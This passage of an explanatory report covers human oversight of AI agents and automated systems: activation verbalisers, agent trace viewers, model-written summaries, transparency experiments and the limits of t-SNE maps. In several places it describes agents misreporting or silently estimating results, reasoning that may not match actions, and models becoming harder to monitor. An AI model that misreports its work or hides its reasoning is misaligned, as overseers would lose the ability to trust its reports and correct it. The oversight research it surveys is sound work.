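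The most discouraging result is about identifying what causes a model's behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected puzzling behaviour from ordinary models and ran experiments to find its causes. For example, Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They then asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The agent did no better with access to an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder than with the transcript alone.

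The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that the edit would change. But for edits that did change the behaviour, only 0.6 percent of descriptions stated that the feature caused it. This helps to explain why verbalisers do better in auditing games. A secret word or hidden goal stands out because it appears nowhere in the conversation, whereas the cause of everyday behaviour is usually a detail of the prompt, which the description mentions alongside many others. The researchers also re-examined four of Anthropic's case studies, including the Russian replies and the rabbit, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. A correct hypothesis from the verbaliser is therefore weak evidence that it used information available only from the model's internal state, though the guesses don't show that the verbaliser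 was wrong.

A fair test would need cases in which reading the model's activations and guessing from the text give different answers. Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs to which the target and the verbaliser respond differently on their own. If the verbaliser switches to the target's answer after receiving the target's activations, it is probably reading them. Each test also needs a comparison with a reader of similar ability that has only the text. To test a claim about causes, researchers would have to use it to predict how the model will behave after a specific change, then make the change.

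The warehouse robot's mistakes would be the most informative cases, as mistakes are for probes. If the robot had treated a crouching worker as part of the boxes, a description of a worker behind some boxes would match the aisle but hide the error. A description of a stationary obstacle would be much more useful to the operator, even though it would be false about the aisle.

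## What should people supervising software agents be shown?

The warehouse robot has cameras and depth sensors, but a software agent has only the text and images that its program passes to a language model. This input, called the context, usually contains the operator's instructions, the files and web pages the agent has opened, the results of tools it has used, and its own earlier messages. The model receives the context again at every step, so a fact missing from the context can affect the next action only if the model learned it in training.

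The context has a maximum length, so on long tasks many agents replace older material with a summary. The trace, the full record of the agent's inputs, messages, tool calls and results, can keep everything. An operator who reads the trace may therefore find a fact that the agent no longer has.

### A missing fact and an outdated one

Suppose a warehouse manager asks an agent to order safety vests.

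| Step | New in the context | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction: order 40 vests, spend at most £500, deliver to Dock B because Dock A is closed | Opens the supplier's website |
| 2 | Supplier's page: £12 per vest | Calculates a total of £480 |
| 3–30 | Size lists, emails and purchasing forms | Fills in the forms |
| 31 | Summary replacing steps 1–30: "40 vests at £12, total £480, limit £500, deliver to warehouse" | Submits the order with the default address, Dock A |
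| 32 | Ordering tool's reply: "Order accepted" | Reports "40 vests ordered for £480" |

The summary left out Dock B, so the vests will go to a closed dock. The supplier also raised the price to £13 after step 2, so the order will cost £520. The manager would need different views to find the two mistakes:

| View | Wrong dock | Old price |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | Not visible | Not visible |
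| Full trace | Visible if the manager compares step 1 with the order | Not visible |
| Context just before the order | Shows that the instruction about Dock B was gone | Shows £12, but not that it is out of date |
| Supplier's invoice | Shows Dock A | Shows £13 |

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "contamination" for cases like the price, where an agent keeps a wrong fact and reuses it. It suggests measuring how long the agent retains the fact, which later steps use it and whether the agent ever retracts it. A display could help by showing where and when the agent got each fact, such as "£12, supplier's page, step 2". The manager would then know before approving the order that the price was about 30 steps old.

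*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar mistakes in a study of 12 people using Magentic-UI, a web agent that displays its trace beside a live browser. In one run, the participant believed the log, which listed three items added to a shopping cart, although the cart in the browser contained two. Another task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six of 12 attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

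### Reading a single trace

An operator can read a short trace in full. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. But a single trace can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts Docent*. A trace of 200,000 tokens, or roughly 150,000 English words, would take ten hours to read at 250 words a minute.

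Trace viewers organise this material. *AgentStepper* (2026) describes one that splits the log into two interleaved conversations, one between the agent's program and the language model and the other between the program and its tools. For the vest order, the first would contain the faulty summary and the second the order itself. The viewer also summarises messages and shows the code as it stood at different points in the run.

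*From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested a visual tool called VibeTrace with 20 people who had used coding agents. They answered multiple-choice questions about excerpts from ten real coding sessions, and were faster and more accurate with VibeTrace than with an ordinary terminal log. However, someone asked where an error lies already knows there is one, while an operator reviewing an ordinary run doesn't have that hint.

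### Editing a message and running the agent again

A viewer can show that the instruction about Dock B was missing from the context, but not that its absence caused the wrong delivery. An operator could test for a causal link by restoring the instruction and rerunning the agent from that point, much as researchers edit a network's activations to find out whether it uses them.

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool developed at Microsoft for such tests. It displays the messages that agents in a team send each other, in order. Before each message, it saves the state of every agent, including the page a browsing agent has open. When a user edits an old message, AGDebugger restores the states saved before it and continues from there. An overview shows each message as a coloured rectangle and each new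 run as a column beside the original.

AGDebugger displays the messages themselves and leaves users to find the errors. It also displays agents' "thoughts", which are notes that an agent logs but doesn't send to other agents. An operator could read about a price rise in one agent's thoughts and wrongly assume that the agent placing the order had the same information.

Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger on two research questions that a team of five agents had answered wrongly. One was how many at-bats a certain New York Yankees player had in 1977, and the agents exchanged 71 messages before answering. Six participants looked for the errors, using AGDebugger for one question and a version without message editing or the overview for the other. Five preferred AGDebugger, but their descriptions of the errors were no better with it. They read for about ten of the 15 minutes before trying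 an edit.

Eight other people then received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. Only two succeeded, both by editing early messages. One told the agents to sort a table before reading the result from it. Participants still rated the ability to go back and edit 4.9 out of 5, and several said it helped them understand what the agents were doing.

A successful rerun doesn't prove that the edit worked, because the same agent can act differently each time. If an agent gets a task right 20 percent of the time without help, five useless edits, run once each, will produce at least one success 67 percent of the time. To tell whether an edit helped, the user has to rerun both the original and the edited version several times.

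Some actions are also impossible to undo. AGDebugger can return an agent to the moment before it sent an email, but it can't unsend the email. Rerunning the vest order could buy another 40 vests, unless developers have connected the agent to a test copy of the supplier's site.

### Searching many traces

A company that runs thousands of agents needs to find problems without opening every trace. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, uses language models to search them. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains that the user's own coding agent writes the plan for a search, which combines two kinds of step. Query steps select, count or group records by fixed rules. Reading steps send each row of a query's results to a language model with a prompt. A search for one kind of failure might work like this:

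1. A query selects 100 traces.
2. A language model receives each trace separately and reports whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and why.
3. A query collects the 100 answers into one row.
4. A single further model call groups the failures by cause.

Docent displays the inputs, prompts and outputs of these steps, and users can require reading steps to wait for their approval. The groups in step 4 depend on the answers in step 2, so if the model misreads a trace, the trace will be counted in the wrong group in the final chart. Only someone who checks the earlier answer against the trace will find the error.

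Transluce used Docent to investigate why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the newer model scored lower because it timed out more often, in 49 percent of its runs compared with 29 percent for the older model. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the newer model was less capable.

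A language model can also find behaviour that a keyword search misses. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes an unexpectedly low score on a cybersecurity exercise. In the traces, agents sometimes refused to carry out key steps, and some refusals contained no obvious keyword.

Users still need to check the model's findings. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes using Docent to look for shortcuts and other failures in agents' logs, then examining a sample of the flagged logs by hand. This measures precision, the share of flagged logs that contain the problem, but not how many problems the model missed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 logs contain a fault, and the model flags 40 logs, 36 of them faulty. Precision is 90 percent, but 14 faulty logs remain among the 960 it did not flag. A random sample of 100 of those would contain no faulty logs about a fifth of the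 time, so a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the model had missed nothing.

### Overviews of an agent's whole output

Some supervisors need to follow what an agent produces over weeks. FARS, an automated research system, started work on 12 February 2026 and produced more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, about one every two and a half hours. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a set of linked charts for supervising such a system and applies them to the first 103 papers.

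One chart places papers on similar subjects close together, with colour showing each paper's review score and size showing its novelty. Others show how topics change over time, which research fields score best and which weaknesses tend to occur together. A researcher might start with the distribution of scores, look up the most common weaknesses and then choose papers to read in full.

Much of this information comes from other AI models. PaperReview.ai, an automated service, reviewed and scored the papers. An OpenAI model extracted the weaknesses from the reviews, and the researchers then checked and standardised them. "Impact" on the charts is the automated review score. Novelty is the average of 1/*f* over a paper's keywords, where *f* is how often a keyword appears in the collection. A paper with one keyword that appears 50 times and another that appears twice would score (0.02 + 0.5)/2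 = 0.26. A misspelt keyword that appeared only once would add the maximum of 1 to the sum. A paper that repeated well-known work could also look novel if no other FARS paper covered the subject.

Pal and Mueller warn that errors in the papers and in the reviews may compound. Later papers generally scored higher, which could mean that FARS improved or that its later papers happened to suit the automated reviewer better. No experts in the papers' fields have formally evaluated the charts. The charts also leave out FARS's execution traces, which Pal and Mueller suggest adding. Without the traces, a supervisor could learn that a paper had weak comparisons but not that the agent had run its experiment on the wrong file.

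### When a model summarises the trace

A summary can reduce ten hours of reading to a few minutes, but whoever or whatever writes it has to decide what matters. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three kinds of summary in a second study, again with 12 people. They wrote the summaries by hand, to imitate what software might produce:

- **Flowchart:** the agent's main actions in order.
- **Citation:** a written justification of the answer, with links to screenshots.
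- **Specification:** a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions.

When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the citations and 65 percent with the specification. The specification also took the longest to use. The comparison is rough because each design came with different tasks. Participants' comments suggest that they often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, which may explain why the flowchart did badly. A flowchart of the vest order, for example, would look sensible, with a price check, some forms and an order.

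A specification could do better by marking "deliver to Dock B" as unconfirmed and listing "price unchanged since step 2" as an assumption. It would still mark the £500 limit as met, because the trace contains a total of £480 and a summary based only on the trace repeats any mistakes in it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' summaries had the same limitation by design, marking a requirement complete if the trace recorded it as complete, even when it wasn't.

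In their third study, 12 people used an interface that combined requirements and assumptions with easier access to the details. They found errors faster than with the original display, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. A tidy summary can apparently make people feel they have checked something when they haven't.

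A model that writes summaries can also miss errors in the trace. *AgentGUI* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, TRAIL, on which leading models located only a small fraction of the errors in raw traces. Newer models may do better, but an operator still needs a way to check them. In *Agentic Dashboards*, Lee, Kuo and Ma (2026) recommend that a dashboard built by an agent keep each chart linked to the data, method and assumptions behind it. They note that these links let people inspect an analysis but do not make it correct.

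Test results are another kind of summary. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. Participants in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment were told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions, yet they failed to fix 43 of 71 defects that the tests didn't detect. A display could show the number of tests passed alongside a list of the requirements that no test covers.

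### Written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can be good evidence of what they believe. If the agent wrote "40 × £12 = £480, under the limit" just before ordering the vests, it was probably treating £12 as the current price, even though that price was wrong.

But the agent's written reasoning may have little to do with its action, as with the explanations that driving models write. The manager can test this by changing the price in the context to £13 and running the agent again on a test site. If it stops because the total exceeds £500, the order depended on the price. If it orders the vests anyway, the budget check in its reasoning had little influence.

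Omissions in an agent's reasoning are harder to interpret. If the reasoning never mentions Dock B, the agent may have lost the instruction about it, or may have received the instruction and ignored it. The context shows which happened, so a trace viewer should display the context beside the reasoning.

Written reasoning can also be missing. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that recent frontier models more often solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The operator then has to rely on the context, the agent's actions and, where available, activation readouts such as those from Anthropic's verbaliser.

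### Who needs which display?

The person approving a single order needs different information from the engineer who improves the agent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for working out these differences. The researchers define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. Oversight is effective if harm becomes less likely or less severe.

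The framework separates the task, including the AI system and its users, from the oversight of that task. Oversight has its own goals, staff and organisation, and may also have its own technology, such as warning systems, dashboards and logs. Designers using the framework describe what each tool does, what signals it gives and how it can fail.

Gaube and colleagues apply this to air traffic control, where AI systems predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, forecast collisions and recommend new routes. They divide oversight into three layers, and the last column extends the idea to the agent that ordered the vests:

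| Layer | Who oversees air traffic | What the technology provides | Equivalent for the vest order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and their supervisors | Warnings of collisions and congestion, and the workload in each sector of airspace | The order awaiting approval, with its price and address |
| Systemic | Experienced controllers, engineers and developers | Replays of incidents, and logs of the wind estimates and aircraft performance behind each prediction | A search for other orders in which a summary dropped an instruction |
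| Compliance | Compliance officers and auditors | Permanent records and audit reports | A record of who approved each order and what they were shown |

Gaube and colleagues argue that monitoring works only if relevant information is available and people notice it and interpret it correctly. The instruction about Dock B was available in the trace, but a manager could easily overlook it among 30 steps. An automatic warning makes a problem easier to notice, but it also creates work. An air traffic controller who gets a collision alert has to understand what triggered it and decide whether it is a false alarm.

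The paper also applies the framework to hiring, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, the framework revealed that two people with formal oversight duties might each leave the work to the other. This shows that the framework can expose gaps in a plan, but it doesn't show that plans made with the framework prevent more harm.

Unlike an aircraft, a software agent can usually stop and wait while its supervisor investigates. Magentic-UI, for example, asks for approval before taking an irreversible action. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted the option to propose an alternative at that point, as well as to accept or reject the action. To help the warehouse manager do that, a request would need to show more than "Submit order?" It could include the £12 price and Dock A, the step at which the agent obtained each, and the original instruction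 to deliver to Dock B.

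## Do such displays help people notice a system's errors?

If a request shows the warehouse manager both the chosen dock and the original instruction, the manager can see that the address is wrong but may still approve the order. Researchers test whether people use such information by giving them more and less detailed displays of the same system and comparing what they do. More detail usually improves people's decisions about a system's recommendations. The evidence that it helps them catch wrong recommendations is weaker, and there is very little evidence about people who only watch a system work.

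Many studies also measure something other than whether people catch errors. People may like a display, trust the system more because of it or feel better informed, and still miss the same mistakes as before.

### Answering, supervising and watching

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 experiments in safety-critical fields, about half of them military. It groups the experiments by the participants' task.

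In six experiments, people responded to a system's proposals, for example by choosing which drone to send on a mission. In three of them, people with more detailed displays accepted more correct proposals and rejected more wrong ones. None found that the extra detail increased workload. With more detail, some groups answered faster and one answered more slowly.

In another five studies, people supervised a system and could step in. Most results were positive. For instance, operators of simulated drones had better situation awareness and a lower workload when the display showed each drone's past and planned path.

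Results from nuclear control rooms are mixed. Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2021) reports three experiments with licensed operators. In the first two, the automation controlled individual components, and the more transparent displays showed its activity beside each component. With these displays, operators responded faster to problems and noticed more deviations in the plant. In the third, an automated agent started up the whole plant, and separate displays showed what it was doing. Operators noticed fewer deviations with these displays than without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not monitor the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. A warehouse operator who has to look away from the camera feed to read the robot's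 map could have the same problem.

In the remaining six experiments, people only watched, which is the hardest job to do well and the one the warehouse operator has for most of a shift. The review found no clear pattern in these experiments. Only one measured people's performance, and it tested whether they spotted threats around a robot rather than the robot's errors. The more detailed display made no difference.

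*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues. The meta-analysis found that more transparency greatly improved accuracy, moderately improved speed and improved situation awareness, but also made people depend more on the automation. The gain in accuracy may not mean that people noticed more errors, because anyone who follows a system that is usually right will become more accurate even if they catch none of its errors.

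### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) measured the two effects separately. They gave 131 students 200 simulated missions each, half with a simpler display and half with a more detailed one. In each mission, two uncrewed vehicles could search an area, and the student had 25 seconds to choose the better one. The choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions along the route, such as rain. An automated adviser recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 percent of the time. After each mission, the students learned whether the adviser's recommendation and their own choice had been right.

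The simpler display showed only how much weight the adviser gave to each factor. The detailed display added graphs of the scores the adviser had calculated, with a symbol for every condition it had taken into account. If the adviser had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph, so a careful student could find the error.

| | Simpler display | Detailed display |
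|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (hits) | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected (correct rejections) | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a right decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

At these rates, the students would make 82.5 right decisions per 100 missions with the simpler display and 86.5 with the detailed one. Nearly all of the improvement came from accepting good advice more often. With either display, the students would accept about seven of the 25 wrong recommendations.

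In practice missions without the adviser, the students had chosen correctly 83 percent of the time. So the adviser with the simpler display made them faster but no more accurate. They were still learning during the practice missions, so by the end of the experiment they might have done better alone.

The detailed display did help the students tell good advice from bad. Psychologists measure this ability with a score called *d*′:

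*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of correct advice that people accept, *F* is the share of wrong advice that they accept, and *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For the simpler display, *H* is 0.86 and *F* is 0.28, so *d*′ is 1.08 − (−0.58) = 1.66. For the detailed display it is 1.95. (Tatasciore and colleagues calculated the score for each student and then averaged, which gave 1.81 and 2.15.)

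If the detailed display had only made the students more willing to accept advice, *d*′ would have stayed at 1.66. To accept 91 percent of the correct advice, they would then have had to accept about 37 percent of the wrong advice, rather than 27 percent. The students used their better judgement almost entirely to agree more often. With the same improvement in *d*′, they could have kept accepting 86 percent of the correct advice and accepted only about 19 percent of the wrong advice.

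Leaning towards agreement was sensible in this task, because three out of four recommendations were right and all wrong decisions were equally bad. It stops being the best strategy once accepting a wrong recommendation is three times as bad as rejecting a correct one. For a robot working near people, an accident could be thousands of times worse than a needless stop, so operators should lean heavily towards stopping, though a better display alone may not make them do so.

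Earlier experiments with similar tasks also found that more transparency made people agree more readily. In two of them, as in 2024, people became better at telling good advice from bad, but mostly by accepting more of the good. But in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with more information rejected fewer of the wrong recommendations. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people don't always study the extra information closely enough to check the advice. If so, a detailed set of graphs might reassure them just because it looks thorough.

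The benefit also depends on how reliable people expect the system to be. In a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, more transparency helped people reject wrong advice from an adviser they knew to be less reliable. It did not help them do so when the adviser was more reliable, which fits the automation conundrum that Endsley described.

### Do confidence labels help?

Tatasciore and colleagues also gave about half of the students a label with each recommendation, either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The students knew that these meant a 90 or 60 percent chance that the adviser was right, and it was right at exactly those rates.

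| Label | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% |
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% |

The students clearly used the labels, but overall they did no better than students without them. They checked the less confident advice more closely but missed more of the mistakes made with high confidence. In a warehouse, the equivalent mistake would be a robot identifying a crouching worker as a box with high confidence.

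An experiment with pilots, by McGuirl and Sarter in 2006, had a better result. The pilots had to deal with ice on an aircraft, and those who could see the automated adviser's confidence level accepted less of its wrong advice. But its low-confidence advice was right only 25 percent of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it, even though this meant rejecting some correct advice too. In the 2024 experiment, even the less confident advice was right more often than not, so rejecting all of it would have made the students less accurate.

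Pharmer and colleagues tested confidence ratings on students who steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions. An automated aid recommended turning left or right and was correct in 28 of 32 cases. The ratings again brought no benefit.

Explaining the aid's criteria before the task seemed to work better. In a separate experiment, 72 students learned in advance that the aid considered safety, efficiency and the rules for passing other ships. They followed its advice more often than students in an earlier study and steered more safely. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the explanation, because the researchers had also changed the aid so that its advice took account of the passing rules, which all the students had learned. The students may have followed the new advice partly because it made more sense to them.

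### Watching a robot or riding in a car

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested displays based on the Army's SAT model on people who only watched a robot. Forty-five college students followed the robot's icon across a map and answered questions about what it was doing. One group saw only the robot's current status. A second also saw which areas of the map would help or hinder it, and a third saw all of this plus its predicted status and the uncertainty.

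The groups' answers did not differ significantly. Trust in the robot increased over the session only in the second group. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference between two groups (about one standard deviation), so it may have missed a modest benefit. Another experiment in the 2022 review, with a similar simulated robot, found that a fuller display improved comprehension and projection.

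Studies of self-driving cars have mostly asked passengers for their impressions. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, showed 216 people a video of a drive through a busy German city. The video could include any of three overlays, showing detected objects, predictions about other road users and the car's planned path. Each person saw one of the eight possible combinations, one of which had no overlays.

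The car drove identically in every version, but people's opinions of it changed:

- With the predictions on screen, participants rated the car's ability to recognise pedestrians at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.7 without them. They also reported more mental effort and more clutter.
- With the planned path on screen, they rated their trust at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.5 without it.
- Their ratings of their own situation awareness did not differ significantly between the eight versions.

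Colley and colleagues interpret these results as a sign of overtrust. People who saw no overlays rated the car highly, though they had little evidence of how well it perceived the street. The overlays flickered and showed some wrong predictions, which exposed some of the software's limits, and people gave lower ratings when they saw them. But viewers may have given lower ratings simply because they disliked the cluttered picture. The researchers acknowledge that a bad impression of one feature could have spread to others. To distinguish calibrated trust from irritation, they would have had to test whether viewers could identify what the software got wrong.

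In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) controlled the errors themselves. They put 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator, where a self-driving car described its surroundings and the reasons for its actions aloud. On one ride, the descriptions were too vague to reveal any mistakes, with every car, van and bicycle called a "vehicle". On the other two rides, the descriptions were specific, and some were wrong, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. One of these rides had 1 wrong description out of 22, and the other had 12 out of 24. None of the mistakes affected the car's driving.

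| Average per ride | Vague | Specific, few errors | Specific, many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (out of 7) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Perceived safety (out of 7) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Button presses | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

Specific descriptions made people more anxious when half of them were wrong, but not when nearly all were correct. That is a reasonable response to a car that keeps misidentifying its surroundings. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but felt a need to keep checking that the car was making the right decisions. This need is a drawback for a passenger who cannot intervene, but checking is part of an operator's job.

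The closest measure of whether people noticed errors is how often they pressed a button, which the researchers asked them to do whenever the car's decisions or explanations made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. On the ride with 12 wrong descriptions, they pressed it about five times on average. Some people may have noticed a mistake without feeling any of these things, so we can't tell from the count how many errors they missed.

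Two other driving studies looked at awareness and the ability to take over. Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, showed 340 people videos of driving with different explanations, paused the videos and asked multiple-choice questions. They report that the explanations improved situation awareness. Trust and mental workload were both highest when the explanations covered what the car had detected and what it meant, but not what would happen next. The questions were about the traffic, such as which road user was in front of the car, so an explanation that mentioned a pedestrian could supply the answer. The study did not test whether people noticed when the car was wrong.

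*When more is less* studied 48 people using a car that sometimes hands control back to its driver. A medium amount of information produced higher awareness and trust and a lower workload. People were slower to take over when the car's assistant was more reliable.

### When an explanation competes for attention

The most discouraging result comes from *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), which tested 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did four jobs at once on a computer: keeping a moving circle on a target, managing fuel, answering radio calls and responding to warning lights. When a model predicted that their workload would become too high, automation could take over one of the jobs. In half the sessions, a display explained the automation's state and reasons.

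This display increased the aviators' workload, which the researchers had expected it to reduce. The aviators became less efficient at handling the four jobs at once and worse at monitoring. They also scored lower on comprehension and projection with the explanations than without them.

It mattered more whether the automation asked before taking over. When it did, the aviators understood the situation better afterward and were better at judging when to rely on the automation. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the explanations by default and letting pilots call them up as needed.

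This advice suits the aviators better than the warehouse operator. The aviators were busy throughout, so anything extra on the screen competed with their existing work. The warehouse operator has long idle stretches and could use them to study the robot's map. In an emergency, though, the operator has only eight seconds, so extra information would compete for attention much as it did for the aviators.

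### Liking, trusting, feeling aware and catching errors

These experiments used very different measures of success, and a display can do well on one and poorly on another.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the display | Ratings of usability or satisfaction | Tatasciore and colleagues: 61 out of 100 for the detailed display, 58 for the simpler one |
| Trusting the system | Questionnaires | Boyce and colleagues: trust rose in one of three groups |
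| Feeling aware | Ratings of one's own awareness | Colley and colleagues: no significant difference between eight versions |
| Catching errors | Share of wrong advice that people reject | Tatasciore and colleagues: 73% with the detailed display, 72% with the simpler one |

The first and last rows show results from the same students. They found the detailed display easier to use, and with it they trusted the adviser more, worked faster and made more correct decisions, but they caught almost exactly the same share of errors. If the researchers had measured only usability and trust, the display would have looked like a clear success.

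Measuring people's trust in a system is a poor substitute for measuring their behaviour. Pharmer and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens of experiments that measured both people's trust in a system and their reliance on it. People who trusted a system more were not significantly more likely to rely on it, and changes in a system's reliability had more than twice as large an effect on trust as on reliance. In their own experiments, Pharmer and colleagues found only weak correlations between trust and reliance.

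People can also overestimate or underestimate their own awareness. Comparisons of SART with question-based measures showed that people who have missed something may still feel well informed. In one experiment in the 2022 review, by contrast, people did better on SAGAT questions with a more transparent display, but their SART ratings did not improve. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART measures confidence in one's awareness more than awareness itself.

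Someone can answer SAGAT questions correctly and still miss an error, because the questions may not cover what the system has detected.

Few of the experiments directly measured whether people caught the system's errors. Tatasciore and colleagues did, as did Pharmer and colleagues and several of the experiments in which people responded to proposals. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured it for software agents and found little improvement. The nuclear operators looked for deviations in the plant, and the Army aviators responded to warning lights. These tasks test attention to the surroundings more than to the automation's own mistakes. The studies of the chatbot dashboard TalkTuner and of passengers' impressions did not test whether people noticed errors.

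### From students to trained operators

Twelve of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review used students or other people without relevant expertise, and some had as few as ten participants. Such studies can show how a display affects attention and judgement in general, but professionals may use it differently. They know what normal operation looks like, so they may find an error without help. They may also have habits that a new display disrupts.

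Experiments with professionals have had mixed results. Besides the nuclear operators and Army aviators, the review includes airline pilots who evaluated an automated planner's suggestions for where to land when their destination was unavailable. The pilots checked the plans less when the planner was more transparent. They may have needed fewer checks because the display already showed what they wanted to know, or they may have skipped checks because the plans looked well reasoned.

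*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment in which 34 ship navigators were asked to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Tatasciore and colleagues include it among the studies with experts that generally support transparency, and also cite it when they warn designers to take care with displays for urgent decisions.

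How often the systems fail is a bigger problem than the choice of participants. The students in the 2024 experiment dealt with a wrong recommendation in one mission out of four and learned the right answer every time, which kept them alert and taught them what errors looked like. If a system were wrong only once in 1,000 recommendations, an operator who behaved like the students with the detailed display would reject about 90 of the 999 correct recommendations and have a 73 percent chance of catching the wrong one. That is more than 120 needless rejections for every error caught. Most operators would soon learn to agree almost every time, and their chance of catching the error would fall.

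Watching a video is even less like supervising a self-driving car. Someone watching a recorded drive at home can't take over the car and is in no danger from its mistakes. Even in the virtual-reality simulator, Omeiza and colleagues could only ask people whether they had felt like taking control.

A direct test would give trained operators each display during ordinary work and count the errors they caught. Suppose a new display raises the share of errors that operators catch from 72 to 82 percent. The test would need about 270 errors with each display to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement. If each operator encountered one error a month, 23 operators would need to spend a year using the old display and another year using the new one.

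## What can displays of complex systems not show?

A display that did well in such a test would still leave things out. Better design can fix some omissions, but others would remain because a screen is flat, people read slowly, a readout needs names for what it detects, and the people who train the readout can be wrong about the facts.

### Flat maps of many dimensions

Suppose engineers want to know whether the warehouse robot's network tends to confuse people with other things. They average its activations for people, boxes, forklifts and pallets, and find that the four averages are equally far apart. A flat plot cannot show this arrangement. Three of the points can go at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but the fourth would have to sit above the page, because no spot on the page is as far from each corner as the corners are from each other.

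A flat map of four equally distinct concepts must exaggerate some of the differences between them. Among any four points on the map, three form an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the shortest distance between points is 1, both sides of that angle are at least 1 long, so by Pythagoras the distance across it is at least √2, or about 1.41. An engineer who saw "person" beside "box" and diagonally opposite "forklift" might conclude that the network is more likely to confuse people with boxes than with forklifts, though the activations give no reason to think so. With 1,000 equally distinct concepts, the farthest pair on the map would be at least 30 times as far apart as the nearest.

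Researchers mostly draw such maps with t-SNE or UMAP. t-SNE, which Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), gives each pair of points a value *p*, which is high if they are close neighbours in the full data, and a value *q*, which is high if they are close on the page. It then moves the points on the page to minimise the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all pairs. Drawing two neighbours far apart, with *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.001, adds 0.46 to the sum. Drawing a distant pair close together, with *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.1, changes the sum by less than 0.005. UMAP, from 2018, links each point to its nearest neighbours and arranges the points on the page as if the links were springs and unlinked points repelled each other.

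Both methods mainly preserve which points are neighbors. The size of a cluster and the distance between two clusters may mean nothing, as *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) demonstrates for t-SNE. At some settings, even random data forms clusters.

The reduction often changes which points are neighbours too. In 2019, Shamus Cooley, Eric Deeds and colleagues measured this in data on gene activity in single cells. They compared each cell's nearest neighbours before and after the reduction, scoring the distortion as 0 percent if the two lists matched and 100 percent if they had nothing in common. In the reduced versions that biologists typically analyse, the distortion was often above 95 percent. At 95 percent, only about two of a cell's 20 nearest neighbours remain on the list. The distortion depends on the data, so it may be lower or higher for activations.

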